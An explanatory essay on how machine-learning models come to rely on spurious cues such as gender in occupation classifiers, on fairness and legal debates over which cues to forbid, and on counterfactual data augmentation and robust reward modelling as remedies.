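# Telling a model which cues not to use: counterfactual data, written instructions and edits to internal features

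## What does it mean for a model to use a cue, and why can data alone not forbid it?

To train a machine-learning model, a developer collects inputs with the right answer for each and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. The procedure lets the model use anything that predicts the answer, which often includes things the developer would rather leave out, such as a job applicant's gender or a user's stated opinion of the work the model has to grade. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) recounts a well-known medical case in which models for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. Researchers have developed several ways of telling a model not to use such features, and explaining them requires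 a few terms.

The *label* is the answer the model has to predict. A *cue* is any feature of the input that a model could use to predict the label, such as a name, a pronoun or the background of a photograph. *Label-relevant content* is the part of the input that people want the answer to depend on.

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) gathered 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations and trained software to predict each person's occupation from the text after the first sentence, which states the occupation. Recruiting tools perform this sort of task. The example here uses only the attorneys and the paralegals, who assist attorneys with legal work. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) reprints one biography in which a man called Peter represents clients in government investigations, and another in which a woman acts as liaison to a victims'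 compensation board. The duties are the label-relevant content, and the cue is gender, which is conveyed by "Peter", "she" and "Ms."

Now suppose the collection has equal numbers of each occupation, but 95% of the attorneys are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, built a training set like this by selecting biographies and, where real ones ran short, rewriting the gender in others. In such a set, gender and occupation are *confounded*, which here means that the cue correlates with the label or with the content relevant to the label. Statisticians often reserve the word for correlations that come from a common cause, but here it also covers those that arise from how someone selected the examples or because the label itself produces the cue. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues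 (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted cues of all three origins in three text collections. In every case, models trained in the ordinary way lost accuracy once the correlation was reversed.

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it when the model is used. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

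A model does not necessarily use a correlation that exists in the data. *Reliance* is how much the model's output changes when someone changes the cue and holds everything else fixed, so measuring it takes an experiment. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) worked with a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must judge, among other things, whether the second sentence contradicts the first. In these pairs, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether a model relied on such surface patterns, they had another model edit them out of the sentences while preserving the meaning, and compared the predictions before and after. They tested BERT, a widely used language model, and its close relative RoBERTa, both trained on the same sentence pairs. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on only six. RoBERTa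 did not rely on patterns tied to contradiction that BERT used.

### How far gender moves the answer

For the attorneys and paralegals it is possible to work out how much reliance to expect. The odds of "attorney" are its probability divided by the probability of "paralegal", and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so zero means a toss-up. Consider a model that has learned the training population perfectly. Matton and colleagues prove that its log-odds split into a part from the job content and a part from the cue:

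log-odds(label 1 | content, s) = log-odds(label 1 | content) + λ(s)

λ(s) = log [ P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0) ]

Here s is the value of the cue, man or woman. Label 1 is attorney and label 0 is paralegal; the paper numbers them the other way round, which only flips the sign of λ. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if content and cue are independent given the label. This assumption means that male and female attorneys have biographies with the same mix of duties, and so do male and female paralegals. If so, gender multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the duties are.

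For a man, λ is log(0.95/0.05) = log 19, or about 2.94. For a woman, it is about −2.94. Being a man therefore multiplies the odds of "attorney" by 19, and being a woman divides them by 19. If the duties in a biography are evenly balanced between the two jobs, only gender affects the prediction, and the model gives "attorney" a probability of 0.95 for a man and 0.05 for a woman. Swapping the pronouns and the name changes the odds by a factor of 361 (19 × 19). A woman whose duties favor "attorney" by ten to one is still classified as more likely a paralegal, because her duties must favor "attorney" by more than 19 to one to change the model's best guess.

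λ describes a particular collection of biographies, not lawyers in general. In the original training biographies, before anyone adjusted the proportions, Matton and colleagues counted 13,064 men and 8,105 women among the attorneys, and 173 men and 973 women among the paralegals. On those counts, learning that the person is a man multiplies the odds of "attorney" by about four, and learning that the person is a woman cuts them to a bit less than half.

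The independence assumption is also an idealization. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies and retrained their classifiers. The classifiers still recognized men's and women's true occupations at different rates. These gaps were smaller than before, but they still tracked the gender make-up of each occupation. Some of the remaining text must therefore work as a *proxy*, a feature that looks permitted but carries information about the forbidden cue. When a feature does this, the split into a content part plus a gender part is no longer exact.

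Real networks also may not learn the population perfectly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a small network that can learn either a simple shortcut or a more complicated true rule. The shortcut competes with the true rule during training and eventually suppresses it, so a model can rely on a cue more than the formula predicts.

### Good on one population, ruinous on another

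Using gender improves accuracy as long as the population stays the same. Suppose, for simplicity, that the duties in each biography point to the right occupation 85% of the time and are equally convincing in every case. A model that uses only the duties is right 85% of the time. A model that also uses gender follows gender whenever the two disagree, because the odds from gender are 19 to one and those from the duties are only 5.7 to one, so it is right 95% of the time. If the correlation reverses, so that 95% of the attorneys are women, the duties-only model still scores 85%, but the model that also uses gender scores 5%.

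Trained language models show a weaker version of the same effect. Matton and colleagues trained six open-weight models of modest size on the 95% collection and tested them on 582 biographies, with gender edited to match the training pattern, balance it or reverse it. The people and their duties were the same each time. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a random member of one occupation as more likely to belong to it than a random member of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. In one of the two training set-ups, the models averaged 0.988 when gender followed the training pattern, 0.747 when it was balanced and 0.271 when it was reversed. Models trained on gender-balanced biographies scored 0.958, 0.949 and 0.938 on the same three tests. Dropping gender as a cue thus lowered AUROC by about 0.03 when gender followed the original pattern and raised it by about 0.67 when the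 pattern was reversed.

The effect also occurs with cues other than gender. The same researchers had models grade mathematics solutions, each followed by a sentence in which the user called the solution correct, called it incorrect or said they were unsure. When the researchers reversed the link between the user's opinion and whether the solution was actually correct, AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.062.

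Grunenwald and colleagues found even lower accuracy for attorneys and paralegals, 8.4% under full reversal, though they had also corrupted a quarter of the labels, which makes the content less predictive and gender more useful by comparison. Their results across occupation pairs are more informative. Ordinary training averaged 28.3% accuracy on the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 58.4% on the five least similar pairs, such as rapper and paralegal. This roughly matches the formula, in which λ has little effect unless the duties described leave the occupation unclear, in which case it determines the prediction.

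### Why the biographies cannot settle the question

On the 95% collection, the model that uses gender performs better, even if the developer wants the duties-only one. The usual safeguard, testing on examples held back from training, will also favor the model that uses gender, because those examples have the same 95% pattern. No biography is labeled to show that gender is off limits. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. They argue that a correlation is rarely spurious because of a property of the data, and more often because of what the developer intended.

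Analysis cannot always recover the intended cue from inputs and labels alone, even by looking for features whose relation to the label stays stable. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows why with an example that has two yes-or-no features, the shape of a handwritten digit and its color. In the first case, shape determines the label with 75% reliability everywhere, while color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one place and 90% in another. In the second case, color determines the label with 85% reliability everywhere, while shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one place and 70% in the other. Pooling the two places gives exactly the same data in both cases: shape and color both agree with the label in 63.75% of examples, only color does in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Yet the model should learn shape in the first case and color in the second. A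 method that tried to infer the stable feature scored 67.2% on new data when that feature was shape and 17.8% when it was color. Lin and colleagues also prove that the ambiguity is general and that only additional assumptions or information can remove it.

Labels that identify each example's source are information of that kind, and they help. Invariant risk minimization, a training method that penalizes a model for using features whose relation to the label shifts between sources, found the right feature in both digit stories. In the experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, it raised average accuracy under reversal from 43% to 79% over ten pairs of occupations. For attorneys and paralegals, it reached only 47%, no better than random guessing between two equally common occupations.

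But this method depends on the correlation varying between sources. Grunenwald and colleagues made up their two sources themselves, with gender matching the occupation's stereotype in 99% of cases in one and 80% in the other, and they already knew which cue they wanted to expose. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that without such variation, even unlimited data can leave the stable features unidentifiable. A stable cue may also be one the model should not use. If most paralegals are women in every city the biographies come from, gender is a stable predictor, and a method that keeps stable predictors will keep it.

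Whether the model should use gender depends on two things outside the collection. One is the population the model will be used on. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) points out that a doctor reading a positive test result should consider how common the disease is among similar patients, and that a so-called spurious cue can supply the same sort of background information. The best value of λ for a man is still 2.94 if the new population resembles the old one, zero if gender and occupation are unrelated there, and −2.94 if the pattern is reversed. In the reversed case, the most accurate model uses gender as heavily as before, but in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues use unlabeled examples from the new population to estimate the proportion of each combination of label and cue, then adjust the model to match. They assume that texts with a given label and cue look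 the same in both populations.

Whether a model should use a cue also depends on what the model is for, and accuracy may not be the deciding consideration. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some notions of equal treatment forbid a cue even where it would improve predictions. Someone estimating how many attorneys an archive of old biographies contains might reasonably use gender. A recruiter searching for attorneys could train a model on the same data but have reason not to use gender, because doing so can reduce women's share of the results. Women are 5% of the attorneys in the example. If the software recognizes 90% of the male attorneys and only 50% of the female ones (invented rates, but in the direction that λ pushes), women make up less than 3% of the attorneys the recruiter sees. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the minority gender's share shrinks in this way whenever the software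 recognizes that gender less often.

### What people can add

So someone has to supply what is missing, and there are three *channels* for doing it: counterfactual data, instructions, and edits to internal features.

A *counterfactual example* is a copy of an input with only one chosen thing changed. For example, Peter becomes Petra and "his" becomes "her", while the clients, the investigations and the label "attorney" stay the same. The 95% collection has few female attorneys and no such matched pairs. Adding these pairs to the training data gives the model examples in which gender changes but the correct answer does not. Whoever writes the copies has to decide which words indicate gender and which describe the job.

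An instruction adds a sentence in ordinary language, such as "judge by the duties described and ignore the person's gender". It needs no new biographies and no access to the model's internals, but the model has to work out which parts of the text the named cue covers and then follow the instruction.

Edits to internal features change the numbers that the model computes while processing the biography, but not the biography itself. Here a person supplies a judgment about the model's own components. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which deals with images, someone looks at the five pictures that most strongly activate an internal feature, along with maps of where in each picture it responds, and marks the feature as belonging to the object or as spurious. *Null It Out* (2020) works on the biographies and uses gender labels instead of inspection. It removes from the text's internal representation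 the directions along which a simple classifier can tell men from women, while leaving "she" and "Ms." in the text.

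## On what grounds is a cue declared off limits?

Before anyone writes a counterfactual example or an instruction, someone has to decide that a cue is off limits. Machine-learning researchers usually express that decision by calling a correlation *spurious*. The word has a fixed meaning in statistics, where a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that comes from chance or from a third variable that affects both of the others. Bell and Wang examined what machine-learning researchers mean by it. They searched a database of research papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free copy online. From a random 200 they kept 49 relevant ones, then added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Each of them read these 65 papers separately and noted how each paper justified its objection to a correlation,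 and they then agreed on a set of categories. With a research assistant, they applied the categories to the other 513 papers and found 222 more relevant ones, for a total of 287.

Only 12 of the 287 papers used a causal definition. Four other grounds were far more common, and some papers used several of them.

| Ground | Papers | What a model may use | What someone still has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
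| Generalizability | 126 | Correlations that hold on unseen data | Which unseen data |
| Relevance | 104 | Correlations relevant to the task | What the task is |
| Harmfulness | 80 | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | Which harms count |
| Human-likeness | 53 | Correlations a person would use | Which people, and how they really judge |

The counts come from published papers, so they show how researchers justify their choices in print, which may not match how they make them in the laboratory. They do show that papers rarely rely on the statistical definition. That definition also fails to separate the cues people want to allow from those they want to forbid. In Bell and Wang's example, the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet brightness could predict the tide fairly well. Conversely, if employers steer women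 away from jobs as attorneys, then gender is a cause of occupation, but a recruiter may still have good reason to forbid its use as a cue.

The four grounds can lead to different conclusions about a single cue. The metal token in the chest X-rays comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 images from three institutions. Technicians at different hospitals place the token in slightly different positions, so its position indicates which hospital took the image, and the hospital predicts how common pneumonia is among the patients.

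By the standard of relevance, the token is off limits because it is not part of the lungs. By the standard of generalizability, it is acceptable while the model is used only in the same hospitals and their habits and patients do not change, but off limits once a new hospital adopts the model. Whether the cue is human-like depends on how one describes it. No radiologist diagnoses pneumonia from a piece of metal, but a good one does consider how common the disease is where the patient was seen. Using the token might catch more cases in hospitals where pneumonia is common and miss more where it is rare, so the verdict on harm depends on how one weighs the extra detections against the extra misses. The remedy also depends on the standard. Cropping the corner of the image removes the irrelevant object, but if the rest of the picture also reveals the hospital, the model may still fail at a new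 one.

Some of the hardest cases involve correlations that are real and stable. Bell and Wang point out that minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so a comment that mentions such a group is more likely to be toxic. A filter that learns this will also penalize people who innocently mention their own identity. More data will not remove the correlation, and the objection to using it is about how the filter treats people. Fairness research has the most detailed vocabulary for such objections.

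### Which routes from group to decision are acceptable

Fairness researchers start from a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions should not depend. But sex and race affect many other things, some of which a decision-maker may reasonably consider. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, handle this with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. A path is a chain of arrows from the protected attribute to the decision.

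They then ask people to label variables along the paths. A *resolving variable* is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A *proxy*, in their sense, is one that the attribute influences and that people think should not affect the prediction. On what they call the skeptical view, every path from the attribute to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The choice between these views matters a good deal when nobody has examined most of the variables, because an unlabeled variable is suspect on the first view and allowed on the second.

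Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that even after people have chosen the resolving variables, they cannot in general tell from statistics on the attribute, features, true outcomes and predictions whether an unaccepted path exists. Different causal graphs can produce identical statistics, so a verdict requires an assumption about what causes what as well as a judgment about which causes are acceptable.

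Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in fall 1973 are the standard test case. Berkeley admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, list the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

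| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at a slightly lower rate in C and E. But more than half of the men and only 7% of the women applied to A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

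A short calculation separates the two paths. If the women had applied to the same departments but been admitted at the men's rate in each, their overall rate would have been 30%, the same as their actual rate. Given where they applied, being a woman therefore had no direct effect on average, and the whole gap runs through the choice of department. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) interprets the same 4,526 applications in this way. The size of the direct effect depends on how the departments are weighted. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants and get admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women, a small advantage for women.

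Whether the gap is unfair depends on why the women applied where they did. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) treats the gap as acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of department, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) explicitly makes the same assumption of free will. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) considers the opposite assumption, that open or covert discouragement kept women away from some departments. In that case the path through department is unfair too, and the university or the society around it is responsible for the whole gap. The table is the same under both assumptions, but a model that predicts admission from department alone, without seeing anyone's sex, would be fair under the first and would reproduce the entire unfair gap under the second.

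Even the finding of no direct effect can be challenged. An unrecorded factor, such as academic preparation, might affect both which department people choose and whether they get in. Men and women within one department would then not be comparable, and equal admission rates could hide unequal treatment. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) notes that most work on causal fairness mentions Berkeley, but that none of it had settled whether the admissions were fair when such hidden causes are possible.

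People can also accept one causal path from an attribute to a decision and reject another. In an example from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), an admissions committee accepts the effect of race that passes through applicants' preparation for college. It rejects the effect that passes through test scores, because that part may reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the test. The instruction "ignore race" would therefore be a poor statement of the committee's policy.

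### Ignoring the group or taking it into account

The simplest way to obey a ban is to withhold the attribute and its obvious proxies from the model. Kilbertus and colleagues show that this works against a proxy if the proxy has no effect on the remaining features. If it does have an effect, the model may need to see the proxy in order to cancel it. Suppose a college signals race and also coaches its students for job interviews. Write P for attendance (1 or 0), X for the interview mark and β for the number of marks the coaching adds. If a model scores applicants by

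score = w₁P + w₂X

then attending the college changes the score by w₁ + w₂β, once directly and once through the interview. The change is zero only if w₁ = −w₂β. With coaching worth 4 marks and one point of score per mark, a model that cannot see the college gives its graduates 4 extra points, and a model that can see it has to subtract 4. Race may still affect the interview mark in other ways, which the benevolent view permits. And an employer who thinks that coached applicants do better work would call coaching a resolving variable and leave the 4 points alone.

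One side of the dispute wants decision-makers to ignore group membership, and the other thinks they must consider it to be fair. A recent dispute over record-keeping shows each side's reasons. Since 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has required larger employers to report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity by job category. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement. The agency's chair argued that the reports may promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The agency also considers the data unnecessary for enforcement and the burden on employers too heavy (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Former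 Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for uncovering patterns of discrimination.

The argument for blindness is stronger for the decision itself than for the records. A recruiter's model can be blind to gender while an auditor who knows everyone's gender checks its results. After deleting names and pronouns from biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues could find the remaining gaps only because they still had gender labels. Without such labels, an auditor can't tell whether a model uses a proxy for gender. The argument for awareness in the decision itself needs more support, because the correction in the college example depends on the accuracy of someone's estimate of β.

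Medicine is a useful test because a group difference may bear on whether a treatment is right for the patient. Laboratories estimate kidney function from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used formula from 2009 also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. The multiplier could delay care, because adults in the United States can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20. If a patient's other values gave an estimate of 18, recording the patient as Black raised it to 20.9, which was too high to qualify.

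Only deleting the multiplier would have made the old formula underestimate Black patients' kidney function on average, which can also cause harm, such as doses of medicine that are too low. In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organizations instead recommended a new formula, refitted from scratch without race. It still underestimates Black patients' kidney function, by about half as much as the old formula would without the multiplier, but it is less accurate than the old formula for everyone else. In 2023 the US transplant network began requiring hospitals to identify Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the lost time, which took records of race even though the new formula doesn't use race.

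### Two legal concepts

US employment law has a separate concept for each worry. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantages one group more than others, without enough justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to an employer that required a high school education or a passing mark on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

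A recruiter's model that marks applicants down for "Ms." raises an issue of disparate treatment. If the recruiter deletes titles and the model then favors a phrase that men use more often, the issue is disparate impact, which courts decide in three steps. The applicant first has to show that the practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

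Avoiding disparate treatment can conflict with avoiding disparate impact. New Haven threw out a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

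In 2026 the federal government largely turned against disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9, argues that the EEOC's guidelines push employers into decisions based on race. It says that disparate impact should serve only to detect likely intentional discrimination, and that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job-related. The opinion also treats a neutral-looking change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That could apply to a developer who corrects for a proxy, as in the college example, to change who gets hired.

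Other agencies are also withdrawing their disparate impact rules or guidelines. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its rule (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department has issued a similar final rule (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

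The statute has not changed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) stresses that the opinion does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, according to NFHA (2026), a fair-housing organization. An employer using a screening model in late 2026 may therefore face little federal pressure over proxies but still lose a private suit over them.

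### Four decisions, and who makes them

These disputes are about four separate decisions that anyone banning a cue has to make: which cue is forbidden, what counts as its presence, which tasks the ban applies to, and what the model should do instead.

Naming the forbidden cue is difficult. In the X-ray case, it could be the metal token or the hospital, and a developer who forbids only the token still allows the model to use the hospital. The committee that accepted one effect of race and rejected another had to specify the causal path it was rejecting, because forbidding race itself would have ruled out both effects.

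The next step is to decide which related features the ban covers. "She" and "Ms." clearly convey gender, but a women's college, a phrase more common among women or a choice of department may convey it too. In the Berkeley admissions case, both sides could agree that sex was off limits and still disagree about whether department was. Banning every feature correlated with gender may leave a model little to predict from, while banning only pronouns may have little effect on its predictions. Researchers also dispute whether anyone can vary race or gender without changing anything else, which is one reason Kilbertus and colleagues work with proxies such as names.

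A cue that is wrong for one task can be right for another. The 2021 formula for estimating kidney function drops race but keeps sex, which a hiring model should normally ignore. A translator needs the pronouns in a text, whatever the text is for.

People most often overlook the decision about what should replace the forbidden behavior. Take the biography from the 95% collection whose duties fit both jobs equally well, for which the model gives "attorney" a probability of 0.95 for a man and 0.05 for a woman. Zero reliance on gender requires only that the answer be the same for both, so 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5 would all qualify. One natural choice is the *blinded baseline*, the model's answer to the same input with the cue removed, which here would ideally be 0.5. Another is to average the answers for the two sexes. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* does this for a version of the Berkeley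 data with added discrimination, because that discrimination affects both sexes and neither one's treatment can serve as the standard. The average depends on how the two answers are weighted. In the biography example, if 70% of the applicants are men, weighting by their share gives 0.68. A developer might also want the model to keep recognizing gender and drop only the stereotype about occupations.

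Developers make many of the decisions about which cues are off limits, often without stating them. Bell and Wang found that researchers who appeal to generalizability rarely specify which new data they mean. Annotators settle smaller questions that add up, such as which words in a biography convey gender or whether an internal feature belongs to the object in a picture. Legislators mostly decide which cues are forbidden and in which areas of life. Title VII lists five attributes and applies to employment, but it does not specify which phrases in a résumé stand in for sex or what score a model should give instead. Courts and agencies settle some of these questions and can later reverse their positions. On October 28, 2026, the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records, which can act as a proxy for race.

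The people affected by a model usually have the least say in which cues are off limits. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) assigns the labeling of proxies and resolving variables to both "modelers and stakeholder". Bell and Wang cite a 2022 proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that parties with differing interests, including the intended users, should define the tests a model must pass. Affected people may also know things that nobody else does. The Berkeley verdict depends on whether anyone had discouraged women from applying to departments A and B, and the women who applied elsewhere could have answered that better than anyone studying the admissions table.

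## What do counterfactual examples tell a model?

People write counterfactual examples in two ways. In a *cue edit*, the writer changes the cue and keeps the label. For example, Peter becomes Petra, but the government investigations stay and the label is still "attorney". This shows the model that the changed cue doesn't matter to the answer. In a *content edit*, the writer changes content relevant to the label and flips the label. Peter keeps his name but now prepares files for the lawyer who handles the investigations, so the label becomes "paralegal". This shows the model that the changed content matters to the answer, and also implies that everything the writer left unchanged is irrelevant to it.

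Both edits break the link between gender and occupation, and the resulting numbers are the same. For example, a dataset might contain biographies of 100 attorneys and 100 paralegals in the 95% pattern, plus one edited copy of each biography.

| | Male attorneys | Female attorneys | Male paralegals | Female paralegals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Copies made by cue edits | 5 | 95 | 95 | 5 |
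| Copies made by content edits | 5 | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| Originals plus either set of copies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the combined set, gender no longer predicts occupation, so its term in the log-odds, λ, is zero. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which is "attorney" for both Peter and Petra. Suppose Peter's duties fit both jobs equally well. A model that ignores gender gives "attorney" a probability of 0.5 for each of them, so its penalty is 0.69 on each. A model that still uses gender as before gives 0.95 for Peter and 0.05 for Petra. Its penalties are 0.05 and 3.00, an average of 1.52, so training adjusts it toward ignoring gender.

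The two edits differ in whether other cues in the text still predict the label. Suppose the attorneys in the collection mention golf more often than the paralegals do, and nobody has noticed. Golf still predicts "attorney" after cue edits, because every copy keeps its label, but not after content edits, because each attorney who plays golf is now paired with a paralegal who does too. Content edits can therefore make cues uninformative even if nobody has identified them, but the editors need to know, and change, everything that should determine the label.

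### What happens when the edits cover too little

Early work on text used cue edits and simple rules. In 2018 Lu and colleagues swapped gendered words but not names, for example changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a doctor who ran because he was late. Later researchers added lists of paired names and worked out how to edit text in languages such as Spanish, where changing one noun's gender requires changing other words too.

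In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, while keeping each review coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the edited ones. It must have relied partly on words that the workers left unchanged, such as those indicating the film's genre. After training on both original and edited reviews, the network scored 81.7% on the original test reviews and 92.0% on the edited ones.

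Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Adding edited sentence pairs to the training data helped on new kinds of text, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. Writing an edit also takes a worker about as long as writing a new example, so the edits had no obvious advantage as training data.

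*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose two sentences both describe two children eating pizza, and an editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second. The editor could equally have changed "two" to "three". If the training data contains only edits to the verb, the number of children appears equally often with both labels, and the model learns to ignore it. Such data gives the model no way to distinguish a relevant feature that nobody edits from a cue it should ignore.

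The same thing could happen with the biographies if every editor turned attorneys into paralegals by changing the verbs and left "admitted to the bar" in place. The model would then learn that bar admission doesn't help distinguish attorneys from paralegals.

Joshi and He analyse a simple linear model with unlimited data. If the editors change all the relevant features, the model gives the cue zero weight and weights the relevant features correctly. If they change only some, the model also gives the unedited relevant features zero weight. In one version of the set-up, this model has a larger error than one trained without edits, unless the edited features carry most of the useful signal.

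They then tested the idea on RoBERTa. They sorted human edits by type and trained the model on 1,400 sentence pairs at a time. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on pairs made by four types of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, no edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
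| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Joshi and He found that training on one narrow type of edit improved a model's performance on that type and worsened it on the others. Training on phrase replacements worked better across types, probably because the category is broad and includes many single-word replacements. Mixing in more types while keeping the amount of data fixed raised accuracy on a different collection of sentence pairs.

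They also found that the workers' edits had strengthened two existing shortcuts: negation words and the number of words the two sentences share. People asked to flip a label quickly tend to use "not", which makes "not" a better predictor of the label than before.

### Reward models and the need for ties

A *reward model* scores answers to a question, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. People often prefer longer or better formatted answers, partly because those answers also tend to have better content, so the model learns to use length and formatting as cues. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that uses content edits to reduce the model's reliance on these cues.

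First, a language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of these qualities. Srivastava and colleagues call the original and the rewrite a *causal* pair, and they label the better version as preferred.

Causal pairs alone are not enough, because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. Suppose the language model makes a good answer to "Why is the sky blue?" less clear by cutting half the explanation. The worse version is now also shorter, so a reward model can get this pair right by rewarding either clarity or length. The table of attorneys and paralegals depended on the assumption that gender stayed the same when the duties changed, but here length changes along with clarity.

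Crome therefore adds *neutral* pairs, which attach the same two answers about the sky to an unrelated question, such as how to reset a router. Neither answer is useful there, so the pair is labelled a tie even though the answers still differ in length.

In training, let Δ be the score of one answer minus the score of the other, and let σ(Δ) be the function that turns this difference into a probability of being preferred, 1/(1 + e^−Δ). For an ordinary or causal pair, with the better answer's score first, the penalty is

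−log σ(Δ)

which shrinks as the better answer pulls ahead. For a tie it is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 in either direction. A reward model that gives two extra points for length does well on the causal pair and pays for it on the tie. One that rewards clarity only when the answer addresses the question does well on both.

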